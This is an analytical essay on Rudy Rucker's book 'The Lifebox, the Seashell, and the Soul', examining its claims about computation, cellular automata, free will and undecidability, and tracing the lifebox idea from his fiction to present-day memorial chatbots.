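# Rudy Rucker's Lifebox and "The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul"

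## What is the book about, and what does it mean by a computation?

*The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (2005) is a long work of popular philosophy by the American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist Rudy Rucker. He explores the idea that everything in the world, from the weather to a person's moods, is a computation, which he calls universal automatism. He admits in the opening pages that he isn't sure he believes it, and says he wrote the book partly to see where it leads.

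Rucker has a doctorate in mathematical logic, and his 1982 novel *Software* imagined copying a particular human mind into a program. In 1984 the physicist Stephen Wolfram published an article suggesting that many natural processes that look random are deterministic computations, too convoluted for anyone to predict. The article fascinated Rucker, who went to meet Wolfram in 1985 and the next year gave up freelance writing to become a computer science professor at San Jose State University. When Wolfram set out his ideas in full in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Rucker (2003) reviewed it for the *American Mathematical Monthly* and proposed the name "Automatism" for its central claim. Rucker published his own book in October 2005. After it went out of print, Rucker (2016) published a second edition under his own imprint in November 2016. It clarifies a few definitions and adds some passages,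 but the three-part title and the basic definitions are the same.

### The title as an argument

The title follows the thesis, antithesis and synthesis of the dialectic of the philosopher Hegel, Rucker's great-great-great-grandfather. A lifebox is a device from Rucker's science fiction. Its owner tells it stories, and it later answers questions in the owner's place. In the title it stands for the thesis that everything, even human consciousness, is a computation. The soul stands for the resistance most people feel to that thesis. Rucker writes that nobody is really going to think that "a wised-up cell phone is ...", and people feel they have something that no mechanical model captures.

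Rucker uses the seashell to reconcile the lifebox with the soul. Some cone shells have markings that look like the output of a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, with each cell's update depending only on its neighbours. The rule is simple and fixed, but the pattern is irregular and keeps producing new shapes. Rucker thinks it "at least possible" that the variety of a mind comes from a computation like this.

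Rucker makes the same argument about physics, living things, minds and societies. He models each as a computation, concedes that the real thing seems richer, and then observes that a computation with enough time and memory can be very rich too. This answers the complaint that computations are too dull to be minds, but it doesn't show that minds are computations. Rucker calls this "possible", which is about as strong a claim as the argument supports.

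### Computation, feasibility and prediction

Rucker defines a computation as "a process that obeys finitely describable rules." The process must be deterministic, so that its present state and inputs fix what happens next. The rules must also give a finite recipe for getting from one state to the next. "Act like yourself" doesn't qualify, because defining "yourself" would require a possibly endless list of how you would behave in every situation.

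Rucker knows that his definition is imprecise, because logicians have shown that "describable" has no exact meaning. If it had one, a phrase of seventeen words could describe the smallest whole number that takes at least eighteen words to describe, which is a contradiction. He accepts the borderline cases, as a physicist would. He also drops the usual assumptions that a computation runs on an electronic machine and stops with an answer. For example, he considers a human life to be a computation, and one that people don't want to stop.

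Rucker calls a computation *feasible* if it gives the desired result in a humanly reasonable time, which depends on the system doing the work. Thinking is feasible for a brain, but in 2005 neither thinking nor simulating the turbulence of tap water was feasible for an electronic computer.

Rucker calls a computation *predictable* if some shortcut gets the same results very much faster. For example, you can tell whether a number is odd or even by dividing it by two and checking for a remainder, but it is faster to look at the last digit, so the long division is predictable. If a computation has no such shortcut, it is unpredictable, and the only way to learn the result is to run it.

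"Very much faster" means exponentially faster, taking roughly *L* steps where the slow method needs 10^*L*. Rucker gives the example of adding 123,456,789 to 987,654,321. Adding column by column takes about ninety small operations, while counting up by ones takes more than a hundred million. In his review, Rucker had complained that Wolfram never properly defined "irreducible", Wolfram's word for unpredictable. Rucker requires an exponential speed-up because almost any computation runs somewhat faster on a machine that does several steps at once, so if every speed-up counted, almost nothing would be irreducible.

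Feasibility and predictability vary independently. Multiplying 7 by 1,000 is feasible and predictable. Replacing every symbol in a galaxy-sized message with a zero is predictable but not feasible. A process can also be deterministic at every step and still have no shortcut to step one billion, and Rucker needs the mind to be a process of this kind.

### Wolfram's four classes, and one rule by hand

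Wolfram began with the simplest cellular automata he could find. The cells form a single row, and each is either 1 (black) or 0 (white). A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram ran them all and sorted the resulting patterns into four classes. He also changed one cell in the starting row to see how far the effect travelled.

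| Class | Behaviour | Example | Effect of changing one starting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Dies out or becomes uniform | Rule 254 | Disappears |
| Two | Repeats, or nests inside itself | Rules 250 and 90 | Stays local |
| Three | Looks random | Rule 30 | Spreads steadily |
| Four | Moving patterns that interact and don't repeat | Rule 110 | Spreads in fits and starts |

Rucker calls classes one and two simple and classes three and four complex. He also calls class four "gnarly", as in tree roots or large ocean waves. Wolfram found the same four kinds of behaviour in other programs, including Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical theory. The classes are rules of thumb, and Rucker grants that the borders between them are blurred. For example, a pattern can look gnarly for a very long time and then settle into a loop.

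Rule 110 is small enough to work with a pencil. *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) gives its eight entries. The top line shows a cell between its two neighbours, and the bottom line shows what the cell becomes:

| 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110, hence the name. The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. That cell has the neighborhood 010, so it stays black. The white cell on its left has 001 and turns black, while the one on its right has 100 and stays white. The second row is therefore 11, and the pattern can grow only to the left. Applying the rule again gives 111. In the next step, the middle cell has the neighborhood 111 and turns white, so the row becomes 1101. One step later, that white cell has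 the neighborhood 101 and turns black again.

```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

Further down, small structures called gliders appear. They keep their shape as they move along the row and change one another when they collide.

Gliders make it possible to compute with the rule. Rucker calls a computation *universal* if it can emulate any other. One computation, Big, emulates another, Small, if adding the same fixed piece of extra input to any input makes Big return what Small would return for that input. A PC does this when it runs a program that imitates an older machine. Rule 110 is also universal, although its whole rulebook is eight bits long.

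Matthew Cook, who worked with Wolfram, proved this using a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. It reads a string of Ys and Ns from the front while cycling through a fixed list of shorter strings. Each time it reads a Y, it adds the current string on the list to the end of the string it is reading. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two results: some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, and Rule 110 can simulate a large class of cyclic tag systems that includes one of these. The program and its data must be carefully encoded in the starting row. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) explains the translation into Ys and Ns. The proof shows what Rule 110 can do with the right input, but does not show how much it computes when it starts from a single black cell.

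### Free will as a test case

Section 4.7 of the book applies the three steps to free will. The thesis is that a person's mental processes are a deterministic computation. This conflicts with people's sense of having free will, since their thoughts and actions don't seem predictable. Rucker reconciles the two with Wolfram's idea that the mind's computation is both deterministic and unpredictable.

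Rucker's examples are everyday decisions. Someone offers you a job or hands you a menu, and you can't immediately say what you will choose. You have to imagine the outcomes, consult your memories and notice how you feel. The state of your mind and the facts in front of you already determine the answer, but you can only reach it by doing the thinking. Rucker had recently decided to retire from teaching. He was tired of preparing lectures and wanted more time to write when the state of California offered its university staff a small payment to leave. Given his frame of mind, he says, the decision was inevitable. But he couldn't have given a firm answer just after the offer, because the computation wasn't finished.

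He replies to three objections:

- *If I am like a program, my free will is an illusion.* Rucker asks whether the objector means by free will the power to make a random choice. If so, an unpredictable computation is all but indistinguishable from a random one, and the brain has no need of quantum events to produce it. He also assumes that quantum physics will itself turn out to be deterministic underneath.
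- *I can prove I am free by flipping a coin.* The coin adds one more bit of input. A deterministic mind decided to flip it and to obey it.
- *I can do the opposite of what I want.* Whatever you did is what you wanted, once the dust settles. And you don't choose your wants from "some little control room".

The reply about the coin is sound. The reply about illusion doesn't address the concern of the people most likely to raise the objection, who want control over their choices and would be no happier if those choices were random. The reply about wants is a large concession, because if nobody controls their own wants, people are free only to find out what those wants together lead to.

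### Is unpredictability enough?

Rucker states his conclusion about free will in a stronger and a weaker form. In the 2016 preface, he writes that free will "works because you can't think fast enough". In section 4.7 he concludes only that thinking "feels like free will", and in the slides for a 2006 talk, *Gnarly Computation*, he ends the argument with a simulated person who "can think it has free will". Wolfram also puts it both ways in *A New Kind of Science*. He calls irreducibility the origin of the "apparent freedom of human will" in the sentence just after the passage Rucker quotes, but elsewhere in the book he writes that rule-following humans can "in a meaningful way show free will".

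The stronger form fails because too many things are unpredictable. Wolfram remarks that an observer might well say that a cellular automaton "just decides to do this or that", although every cell follows a rule. *Free Will and Physics* rejects unpredictability as a test of freedom because even a fairground automaton can be unpredictable. Freedom doesn't seem to require unpredictability either. A friend who orders the same dish every week, for reasons you know well, is easy to predict but no less free. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats freedom as the capacity to make choices and control the resulting actions, whether or not anyone can predict them.

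Rucker also claims more than his definition supports when he writes that neither he nor anyone else could predict his decision to retire. The definition rules out only exponentially faster shortcuts. A machine that ran a faithful copy of his brain at ten times the speed, with the same inputs, would produce the decision before he made it. Such a machine may be unfeasible to build, but only because of hardware limits. A theorem in the physicist Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) comes closer to supporting Rucker's claim. It shows that any general method for working out what decision-makers will decide within a time limit must, for some decisions, take longer than the limit. But the theorem is about methods meant to cover every possible decision-maker, so it doesn't rule out a quick and correct prediction of one person's decision.

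A thought experiment suggests that a simulation's speed doesn't affect whether the person it simulates is free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook named John, who some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his apartment and his brain overnight, then simulate everything on a computer locked in a safe. The simulation correctly computes what he makes for breakfast. It is hard to see why John's freedom should depend on whether it finishes before or after he eats.

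Unpredictability does explain well how choosing feels from the inside. An outsider with a fast machine might know what someone will choose, but the person deciding usually can't find out except by deciding. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) makes almost the same distinction between free will and the feeling of it. It defines free will as the power to break the laws of physics, which nobody has, and the *feeling* of free will as knowing that one can reach a better choice by computing. Lloyd's "Turing test" likewise consists of yes/no questions about whether one regards oneself as free. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Rucker thanks in his preface, admits in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that studying unpredictability in place of free will is a "bait-and-switch". He defends it on the grounds that progress on old philosophical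 riddles usually comes from replacing them with questions that someone can answer.

Rucker's retirement story contains a better argument than the one he draws from it. The decision seems his own because his tiredness and his wish to write brought it about, and this would be so even if his wife had seen it coming for months. Krumm and Müller try to make this idea precise by asking whether every successful simulation of a person must contain some counterpart of the thoughts that led to the choice. If it must, those thoughts are the source of the choice, whenever the prediction arrives. They conjecture that this holds for most computations and show that it does for a standard textbook design of universal machine. But they also describe a universal machine that keeps nearly all of its simulated data encrypted, so that no simple procedure could find the thoughts inside it, and they leave the conjecture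 unproved.

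## Does the book show that everything is a computation, and what did reviewers think?

Rucker's account of free will assumes that the mind is a computation. He leaves universal automatism, the wider claim that everything is a computation, to the book's last chapter, and he wavers over whether it is true. He wonders whether it is just "a kind of byte blindness" among people who work with computers. Similarly, people in the Middle Ages explained the body by four elements, and at the start of the industrial age the universe might have seemed like a big loom or steam engine.

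In September 2004, while finishing the first draft of the chapter, Rucker stood up to his neck in the Big Sur River in California and thought, "This isn't a computation. This is water." He decided that he was tired of explaining the world by any single substance. Then, on a diving holiday in Micronesia, he went kayaking in Palau, where the clouds, corals and shoals of fish looked to him like computations. By March 2005 he was again saying that reality is made of gnarly computations. On his blog, he listed his "ambivalence about how to end the book" among the topics of a lecture on the chapter. Neither outing is evidence about whether everything is a computation, so that claim has to be judged by the chapter's arguments.

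### Eight views of what exists

Rucker distinguishes three classes of processes in the universe: thoughts, physical processes and computations. A thought is a mental process that some idealised person might have, and a physical process is one that might take place in the actual world. He argues that every computation is also a physical process, because some physical system could in principle carry it out, and a thought, because a person could in principle understand its rule, however long the rule is.

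That leaves three regions that may or may not be empty: thoughts that aren't physical, physical processes that nobody could think, and thinkable physical processes that aren't computations. Two options for each region make eight ontologies, which the second edition numbers from zero:

| View | Non-physical thoughts? | Thinkable physical processes that aren't computations? | Unthinkable physical processes? | Rucker's examples |
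|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Universal automatism | No | No | No | Stephen Wolfram, Edward Fredkin, Alan Turing |
| 1. Mechanism | No | No | Yes | |
| 2. Physical antimechanism | No | Yes | No | Roger Penrose, Nick Herbert |
| 3. Common sense | No | Yes | Yes | |
| 4. Supernaturalism | Yes | No | No | "New ager" |
| 5. Computationalism | Yes | No | Yes | |
| 6. Idealism | Yes | Yes | No | Kurt Gödel |
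| 7. Plenitude | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Rucker lists the physicists Penrose and Herbert under the view that people can do more than digital machines because people are continuous physical beings. He lists the logician Gödel under the view that the mind exceeds even physics. In a note to the first edition, Rucker adds that some things might be neither thoughts nor physical processes, which would double the number of views to sixteen.

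Rucker admits that universal automatism seems less compelling as one option out of eight. He sticks with it "for now", but he finds plenitude tempting because the details of the world always turn out to be more complicated than anyone expects. The seven alternatives shouldn't make anyone much less confident in universal automatism, because being consistent with Rucker's definitions doesn't make a view likely.

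### Are almost all complex computations universal?

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence compares computations with each other. It holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are computations "of equivalent sophistication". Rucker restates this in four steps:

1. "Not obviously simple" becomes "complex", meaning class three or class four.
2. He sets aside the claim that natural processes are computations, since that is universal automatism. What remains is that almost all complex computations are equally sophisticated.
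3. He takes "equally sophisticated" to mean that the computations can emulate each other.
4. Some complex computations are universal, and anything that can emulate a universal computation is universal too. So almost all complex computations are universal.

A discovery about the halting problem creates a difficulty for this version. Given a quick test for whether a computation has reached some target state, such as displaying an answer, the halting problem is to tell in advance which inputs will never bring the computation to that state. Running the computation isn't enough, because if it hasn't reached the state yet, it still might. The problem is solvable if another computation can identify exactly the inputs that never lead to that state.

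Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem of a universal computation is unsolvable. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered, and U is a universal machine that takes a pair of numbers (*n*, *m*) and does whatever machine *n* does with input *m*. Suppose also that a detector, D, could pick out every pair on which U runs forever. You could then build a machine A that takes a number *n* and runs U and D in parallel on (*n*, *n*). If U halts, A returns U's answer plus one. If D signals that U runs forever, A returns zero. A therefore always halts. A is itself a Turing machine, so it has a number, *k*. When A is given *k*, it halts, so U halts on (*k*, *k*) with the same answer. But A must return U's answer plus one, which would make A's answer one more than itself. This is impossible, so D can't exist.

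In the 1940s the logician Emil Post asked whether every computation with an unsolvable halting problem is universal. In 1956 Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that the answer is no. Infinitely many levels lie between the solvable computations and the universal ones, and some pairs of computations at these levels can't emulate each other in either direction. Rucker explains in a note that Friedberg and Muchnik used a looser comparison than emulation, in which one computation can consult an imaginary oracle that supplies all of the other's results. Some computations with unsolvable halting problems can't match a universal one even with that help, so they can't emulate it without help either.

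Wolfram knew of these results when he framed his principle, and Rucker's notes give his two replies. Wolfram first points to the words "almost all" in the principle. He says in-between computations exist but almost never turn up in nature. His second reply relies on the word "sophistication". Logicians use a universal computation to build their in-between examples, so he thinks the examples are as sophisticated as universal ones in some sense that nobody has yet defined.

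Rucker agrees that all the constructions he knows of use a universal computation somewhere, but thinks it "capricious" to conclude that every in-between computation must. He compares in-between computations to the transcendental numbers, which aren't solutions of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The first known examples of these numbers were artificial, such as a decimal with ones in the 1st, 2nd, 6th and 24th places and so on. Mathematicians later proved that pi is transcendental. Rucker suspects that the random-looking Rule 30 will turn out to be an in-between computation.

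Rucker has the stronger argument about sophistication, because an undefined sense of the word can't support a principle. Both men are guessing about "almost all". Infinitely many exceptions can still be rare, and neither man can point to a natural process that anyone has proved to be an exception.

### Unsolvable problems in nature

Rucker retreats to a weaker claim, the Natural Unsolvability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, most complex computations in nature have an unsolvable halting problem for at least one choice of target. Given Turing's theorem, Wolfram's principle implies the hypothesis, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a computation can have an unsolvable halting problem without being universal. Rucker (2004) recalled in *Natural Unsolvability* that he had wanted John Brockman, who ran the website Edge, to include the hypothesis in the site's annual question, but Brockman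 found it too complicated.

Rucker's everyday examples include which changes to the Earth's orbit would keep it safe from collisions forever, and which people will never get rich. He doesn't prove that any of these problems is unsolvable. His most exact example uses the powers of three written in binary, one under another: 1, 11, 1001, 11011 and so on. The rows look gnarly or random, and Rucker thinks it likely that no computation can detect every string of bits that never appears in any row.

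This example is wrong, because every string appears. The leading binary digits of 3^*n* depend only on the fractional part of *n* × log₂ 3. Since log₂ 3 is irrational, those fractional parts come as close as you like to every value between 0 and 1, so every string that starts with a 1 begins some power of three. A string that starts with a 0 appears too, because you can put a 1 in front of it and find the longer string. The halting problem that Rucker proposes is therefore solvable, since the detector can output "it will appear" every time. His hypothesis could still be true of the powers of three with some other target. But the mistake shows that a pattern's appearance is weak evidence that it contains an unsolvable problem.

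Finite size is also a problem for the hypothesis. In another note, Rucker grants that a cellular automaton on a finite grid must eventually repeat itself, which makes any halting problem about it solvable in principle. He points out that a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells with three states each has 3^1,000,000 possible patterns, so nobody could wait for the repeat. This matters in practice, but Turing's theorem is about what is possible in principle, so the hypothesis can apply only to idealised natural processes with unlimited room and time. Rucker idealises people in the same way, because a life that ends would otherwise count as class one.

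### Are there shortcuts?

Wolfram also claims that most complex computations in nature have no exponentially faster shortcut, a claim Rucker calls the Principle of Computational Unpredictability. This principle is independent of the claim about unsolvability. A halting problem is about whether a process will *ever* reach some state, while the principle is about how quickly you can work out its state at a given time.

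Wolfram offers a short argument that no method can predict a universal system's behavior faster than the system itself runs. A universal system can emulate any system, including one designed to predict it, so a successful predictor would in effect have to run faster than itself.

Rucker refutes the idea that universality guarantees unpredictability with a deliberately wasteful program. The program runs any universal computation, but after each step it doubles the number of marks on some scratch paper. What used to take *n* steps now takes roughly 2^*n*. The wasteful version gives the same results, so it is still universal, but running the original predicts those results exponentially faster.

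Without that argument, the evidence for the principle is that nobody has found shortcuts for the natural processes that Wolfram and others have looked at. This evidence is weak because shortcuts are easy to miss. Wolfram once proposed a very simple model of the stock market whose output looks random. His assistant Kovas Boguta pointed out that the model is equivalent to Rule 90, a class two rule, and that there is a fast way to compute its distant rows.

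Rucker knows that the principle could fail. Positional arithmetic and calculus both gave people exponential shortcuts that earlier generations hadn't imagined. He pictures finite minds so far ahead of ours that they could scan the Earth and in seconds work out every detail of the next day, down to people's dreams. He has spent many pages arguing that such minds can't exist, but he concedes that "maybe I'm wrong."

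### Truths that no theory can prove

The chapter builds up to the Principle of Natural Undecidability, as Rucker calls it in the second edition. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check its proofs. Rucker calls a system correct if it never proves anything false. A sentence is undecidable for a system that can prove neither it nor its negation.

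Rucker sketches the argument in section 6.4 and in the appendix. It runs as follows:

1. Take a process with an unsolvable halting problem, and any correct formal system for science.
2. For each input, there is a sentence stating that the process will never reach its target from that input. Suppose that the system could prove every true sentence of this kind.
3. A program could then go through the system's proofs in order of length and wait for the sentence about a given input to turn up. Because the system proves nothing false, the sentence would turn up only for inputs that really never reach the target, and by step 2 it would turn up for all of them.
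4. That program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So at least one true sentence has no proof. The system can't prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

There must be infinitely many such sentences. If there were only finitely many, you could give the program a list of them, and it would solve the halting problem after all.

This much is a theorem, but to apply it to the weather or a growing cow, Rucker has to conjecture that the process is a computation and that it has an unsolvable halting problem. In his 2016 preface he promises "a proof" of the principle, and he ends the appendix with "QED, baby". He has proved only that if the Natural Unsolvability Hypothesis is true, then most complex natural processes have undecidable truths. At the start of the chapter he writes that this holds for "any complex naturally occurring process", but his hypothesis covers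 only most of them.

The theorem doesn't identify any particular undecidable sentence about nature. Rucker lists some candidates, including the claims that no cow's spots will ever spell your first name and that nobody will ever bounce a golf ball off a putter a thousand times in a row. The argument gives no reason to think that either is undecidable, and a golfer could refute the second by completing the thousand bounces.

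The result also can't support the book's thesis, universal automatism, because it assumes that natural processes are computations. The chapter's best mathematics is about what would follow if the thesis were true.

### Is the thesis trivial?

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. A standard objection is that it sets too low a standard for what counts as computing. John Searle argued in 1990 that, by that standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program's steps. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988. A common reply, which David Chalmers developed, is that matching one run of a program isn't enough, because the wall would also have to respond correctly if it were given other inputs.

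Rucker can make the same reply. His definition requires the rules to specify what the system will do next "in any given state", and a record of what a wall happened to do doesn't specify that. The definition is weaker where it relies on the words "finitely describable", which he admits have no exact meaning. In practice he takes them to cover scientific laws as well as programs, and by the end of the book he calls computing a way to speak of "the dance of natural law". On this reading, his thesis is that the world is deterministic and that its laws have a finite description. That claim isn't trivial and could be false, but people believed it long before there were computers, and it gives no reason to think that a mind is like a program in any more specific way.

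The definition also lets new inputs arrive while a computation is running. In slides for a talk at MIT in October 2005, Rucker describes the world as many computations at high and low levels, with no need for a single master computation underneath. A person's moods could be one of these computations. But if the rules for a mood fail to predict it, a defender can always say an outside input changed it. The claim is testable only if someone specifies the rules and inputs beforehand, and Rucker has only analogies for moods and societies.

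### Quantum randomness

The thesis is most clearly open to refutation on determinism. Standard quantum mechanics gives only the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, and on the usual interpretation nothing determines in advance when it will decay. Rucker concedes that if quantum mechanics is the final theory, the random processes it describes aren't computations.

He answers with physicist John Cramer's transactional interpretation. As Rucker describes it, a system has a definite state even before anyone measures it, but this requires that effects can influence their causes backward in time. He has a good reason to accept this requirement. John Bell showed in 1964 that no theory can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics if particles carry definite properties, influences travel no faster than light, and those properties are independent of the measurements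 that experimenters later choose. Influences from the future would violate the last condition.

However, Cramer's interpretation doesn't restore determinism by itself, because it leaves to chance which possible outcome occurs. Rucker's definition of a computation also calls for a step-by-step recipe that runs forward in time, and no such recipe can work if later events help determine earlier ones. Rucker would need a further computation that produces past and future together, and there is no experimental evidence of one.

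Quantum mechanics doesn't refute Rucker either. Experiments haven't settled which interpretation is right, and some are deterministic, such as the many-universes interpretation, in which every outcome happens somewhere. Universal automatism therefore depends on an open question in physics, and Rucker prefers a deterministic interpretation mainly because it would save his thesis.

### Reviews

Reviewers disagreed about the book's quality and its conclusion. *Kirkus Reviews* called it "Charmingly written and thought-provoking" in 2005 and noted its many illustrations. But the reviewer explained Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence as the idea that "everything is ultimately a computation", which is actually universal automatism.

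*Publishers Weekly* called it a "muddled book" and a cross between Timothy Leary and Bill Gates. The reviewer complained of "facile pop psychology" and expected most readers to get lost in "bogs of poorly explained mathematical logic". The complaint about the logic is partly fair. Rucker defines his terms carefully, but he needs many of them, and he is "a little embarrassed" by how hard the middle of the last chapter is. He advises first-time readers to skip that part.

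On his web page for the book, Rucker quotes other reviews but not the one in *Publishers Weekly*. The *San Francisco Chronicle* compared the book's value to that of Plato's *Republic* because both let readers see the world in a new way. It also liked the short stories that illustrate his points. *Library Journal* said that he "convincingly argues" that the computational view can shed light on reality, but that he ultimately sees the world as beyond computation. The latter view fits his mood in the Big Sur River better than the answer he settled on after Palau.

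The page also has endorsements. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, enjoyed the mixture of biography, science fiction and computer science course, and the mathematician John Allen Paulos found the book fun to read. Wolfram predicted that it would become a classic for people who thrive on new ideas, but he was not a neutral judge because the book is about his own work. Another endorser, John Walker, was not neutral either, as he had hired Rucker at the software company Autodesk.

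The book seems to have received few serious reviews. Rucker's page quotes none from a scientific, mathematical or science fiction journal, and the notices in *Kirkus* and *Publishers Weekly* are too short to test any of his arguments.

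## What is a lifebox, and has anyone built one?

In Rucker's title the lifebox stands for universal automatism, but it is also a design for a product, which makes it easier to judge because people can build it and see what it does. In section 4.5 of the book, Rucker offers it as an alternative to copying a brain. A brain holds its information in the shapes of its nerve cells, its chemistry and its passing electrical currents, and he isn't sure anyone will ever be able to read it all out. He proposes "a much weaker form of copying a personality", which involves copying only the person's memories and the connections among them.

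### How the device works

The lifebox prompts its owner for stories, sorts the spoken answers with simple language software and asks follow-up questions. Rucker's short story "Soft Death" (1986) includes an example, and he reprinted part of the story in a January 2024 blog post, *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality*. The box asks a man called Leckesh about the first machines he remembers. He mentions his mother's vacuum cleaner and the cartoons it used to interrupt. The box says it will come back to the vacuum cleaner, but first asks what he liked about Bugs Bunny.

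The answers go into a database. The owner links some of them by hand, and the software links others based on the course of the conversation or wherever two stories share a word. When somebody else asks a question, the software picks out trigger words, searches the database for them and returns what it finds. Rucker didn't expect it to reason. In 2005 he called it "some compact digital memory with a little extra software" and thought it shouldn't be too hard to make.

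Rucker's main example comes from his novel *Saucer Wisdom* (1999), in which aliens show a man named Frank Shook the future. Shook watches a white-haired man named Ned pace around his backyard, telling his life story to a black plastic box the size of a cigarette pack. Shook then skips ahead to after Ned's death, when two of Ned's grandchildren are playing with a copy of the box. Billy asks about Grandpa's first car. The box starts describing an electric Honda and mentions that Ned used it for dates. Billy's sister asks about the first girl Ned dated, and the box tells them about her. So far the design explains the box's answers, since "car" leads to the Honda story and the Honda story leads to the dates.

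Then the girl checks that her mother is out of earshot and asks whether Ned and his dates had sex in the car. The box replies that she is a little too young to hear about that, and offers to tell her more about the car. A search for trigger words would instead return whatever Ned had recorded on the subject. To refuse, the box has to detect that the question is improper and that a child is asking it. The box in the story can therefore do more than the one in the design. Ned could have marked some stories as unsuitable for children, and the box might recognise a child's voice, but section 4.5 mentions neither.

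The second edition adds another method, this time to section 1.1:

1. Collect all of a person's recorded words and images.
2. Search them for passages that match the question.
3. Use rules of syntax to merge those passages into a coherent answer.

None of this is in the 2005 text. Rucker's blog post *Making a Lifebox*, from December 2010 and updated in 2016, has the same three steps. He says he usually answers questions this way himself, by looking for vaguely related scraps of thought and sticking them together.

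The new passage refers readers to section 4.5 for more detail, but that section still describes the device that interviews its owner, so the second edition contains two designs. The newer one doesn't use interviews. It suits a novelist who has put millions of words online, but it would be little use to Ned, who never wrote anything down.

### Running someone else in your head

Rucker thinks the links matter as much as the memories because they record a person's sensibility, or "characteristic way of jumping from one thought to the next". Memories and links can't act like a person by themselves, but he thinks they can when another person studies them. He compares them to software that runs only on very specialised hardware, namely somebody else's brain.

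Rucker uses the word *twinking* for simulating someone internally. He has twinked Jack Kerouac, Kurt Gödel, Joey Ramone and the painter Pieter Bruegel, among others, by studying their work until he could imagine thinking like them. He says great artists owe their immortality to admirers who do this well. Most people will never write a book or appear in a film, and a lifebox would give them the same chance at immortality.

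Rucker calls a lifebox's memories and links an "emulation code", but by his own definition one computation emulates another only if it gives the same result for every input. A Kerouac enthusiast can produce a sentence that sounds like Kerouac, but nobody can check whether Kerouac would have written it. Rucker also argues that people can emulate each other because people are universal computers. If they are, some set of instructions would make one person respond exactly as another would, but a collection of anecdotes, however well linked, isn't necessarily that set.

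Rucker isn't consistent about what the finished device would be. In section 1.1 of both editions he writes that it "ends by creating a simulation of its owner". At the end of section 4.5 he doubts that his lifebox would be him, and says that without "some radically more powerful software" it would be another work of art, like a shelf of his collected works. The two statements are compatible if the device simulates only a conversation with its owner, which is all the 2005 design could do. Turning a lifebox into a conscious mind is a separate project, which he takes up in the next section of his book.

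### What Rucker and others built

The idea began in the novel *Software*, in which robots on the Moon extract the mind of Cobb Anderson, the man who designed them, by eating his brain and analysing it. They run the result on a supercooled computer, carried in an ice-cream truck, that controls a robot body. Four years later, in "Soft Death", Rucker coined the word "lifebox" and replaced the brain-eating with a couple of weeks of conversation.

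In November 2009 Rucker and Leon Marvell presented a joint paper, *Lifebox Immortality & How We Got There*, at a media art conference in Melbourne. It is written as if at the end of the century, when lifeboxes are everywhere, and Marvell plays a historian explaining where they came from. Rucker's half is section 4.5 with small changes and a new ending. He now says that the lifebox wouldn't be "a living copy of me" but could be "exceedingly lifelike" even without any intelligence.

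Rucker put a version online a year later. In December 2010 he met Bruce and Sue Wilcox, whose chatbot Suzette had just won the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs designed to pass as human. The next day he read an essay by the critic Mark Dery that mentioned the lifebox, and that finally prompted him to build one. "Search Rudy's Lifebox" is a web page that runs a Google search of his site, and Rucker wrote at the time that "AI is not in the picture here at all."

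Dery objected in the comments that a lifebox is supposed to be interactive. He wanted a virtual Rudy he could argue with, and if a searchable archive was enough, any writer's collected works were already a lifebox. Rucker conceded that he had made "a kind of Rudy-data engine" that still needed a chatbot on top, but he hoped "fairly cheap tricks" would be enough for the chatbot. The program could add keywords from the last few questions until only a few passages matched, then quote a couple of sentences from one of them and fix the tenses. He thought irrelevant answers would be acceptable because people drift off topic too.

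Other people have come closer to the 2005 design than Rucker has. In 2016 the journalist James Vlahos recorded his dying father's life story and turned it into a chatbot. He later co-founded HereAfter AI, whose app interviewed users and played back their recorded stories when relatives asked questions. The USC Shoah Foundation filmed Holocaust survivors answering long lists of questions, so that software could respond to museum visitors' questions with the best-matching clip. Both systems do what section 4.5 requires by storing a person's own words and finding the relevant ones, without reasoning.

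### Was Rucker first?

Rucker feels he hasn't had the credit he deserves. In the 2016 edition, he added a complaint that the companies building virtual selves "never seem to mention my name", and he ends the 2024 post with "So give me some credit." In *Digital Immortality Again* (2011), though, he reports getting "a passing mention" in a *New York Times Magazine* article about what happens to people's online lives after they die.

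Rucker has a strong claim to the word "lifebox", which he first published in September 1986. In *Pisa Talk* (2019), he also said he was the first to write about copying a mind into software and loading it onto a robot. In the 2024 post, he admits that Wikipedia lists earlier fiction about uploading minds, and claims only to have been first to treat it "in a semi-realistic way that matches our current technology". The narrower claim is more reasonable, because earlier novels had described similar ideas. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores the citizens of a city between their lives, and in John Sladek's *The Müller-Fokker Effect* (1970), a man's mind ends up on computer tape.

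Neither novel contains a lifebox, and neither does *Software*. The robots in *Software* copy a brain, while a lifebox copies only what its owner tells it. Rucker makes this distinction in *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, but he now tends to treat the two ideas as one, and in a 2023 interview with the novelist John Shirley he says that the lifebox "appears in *Software*".

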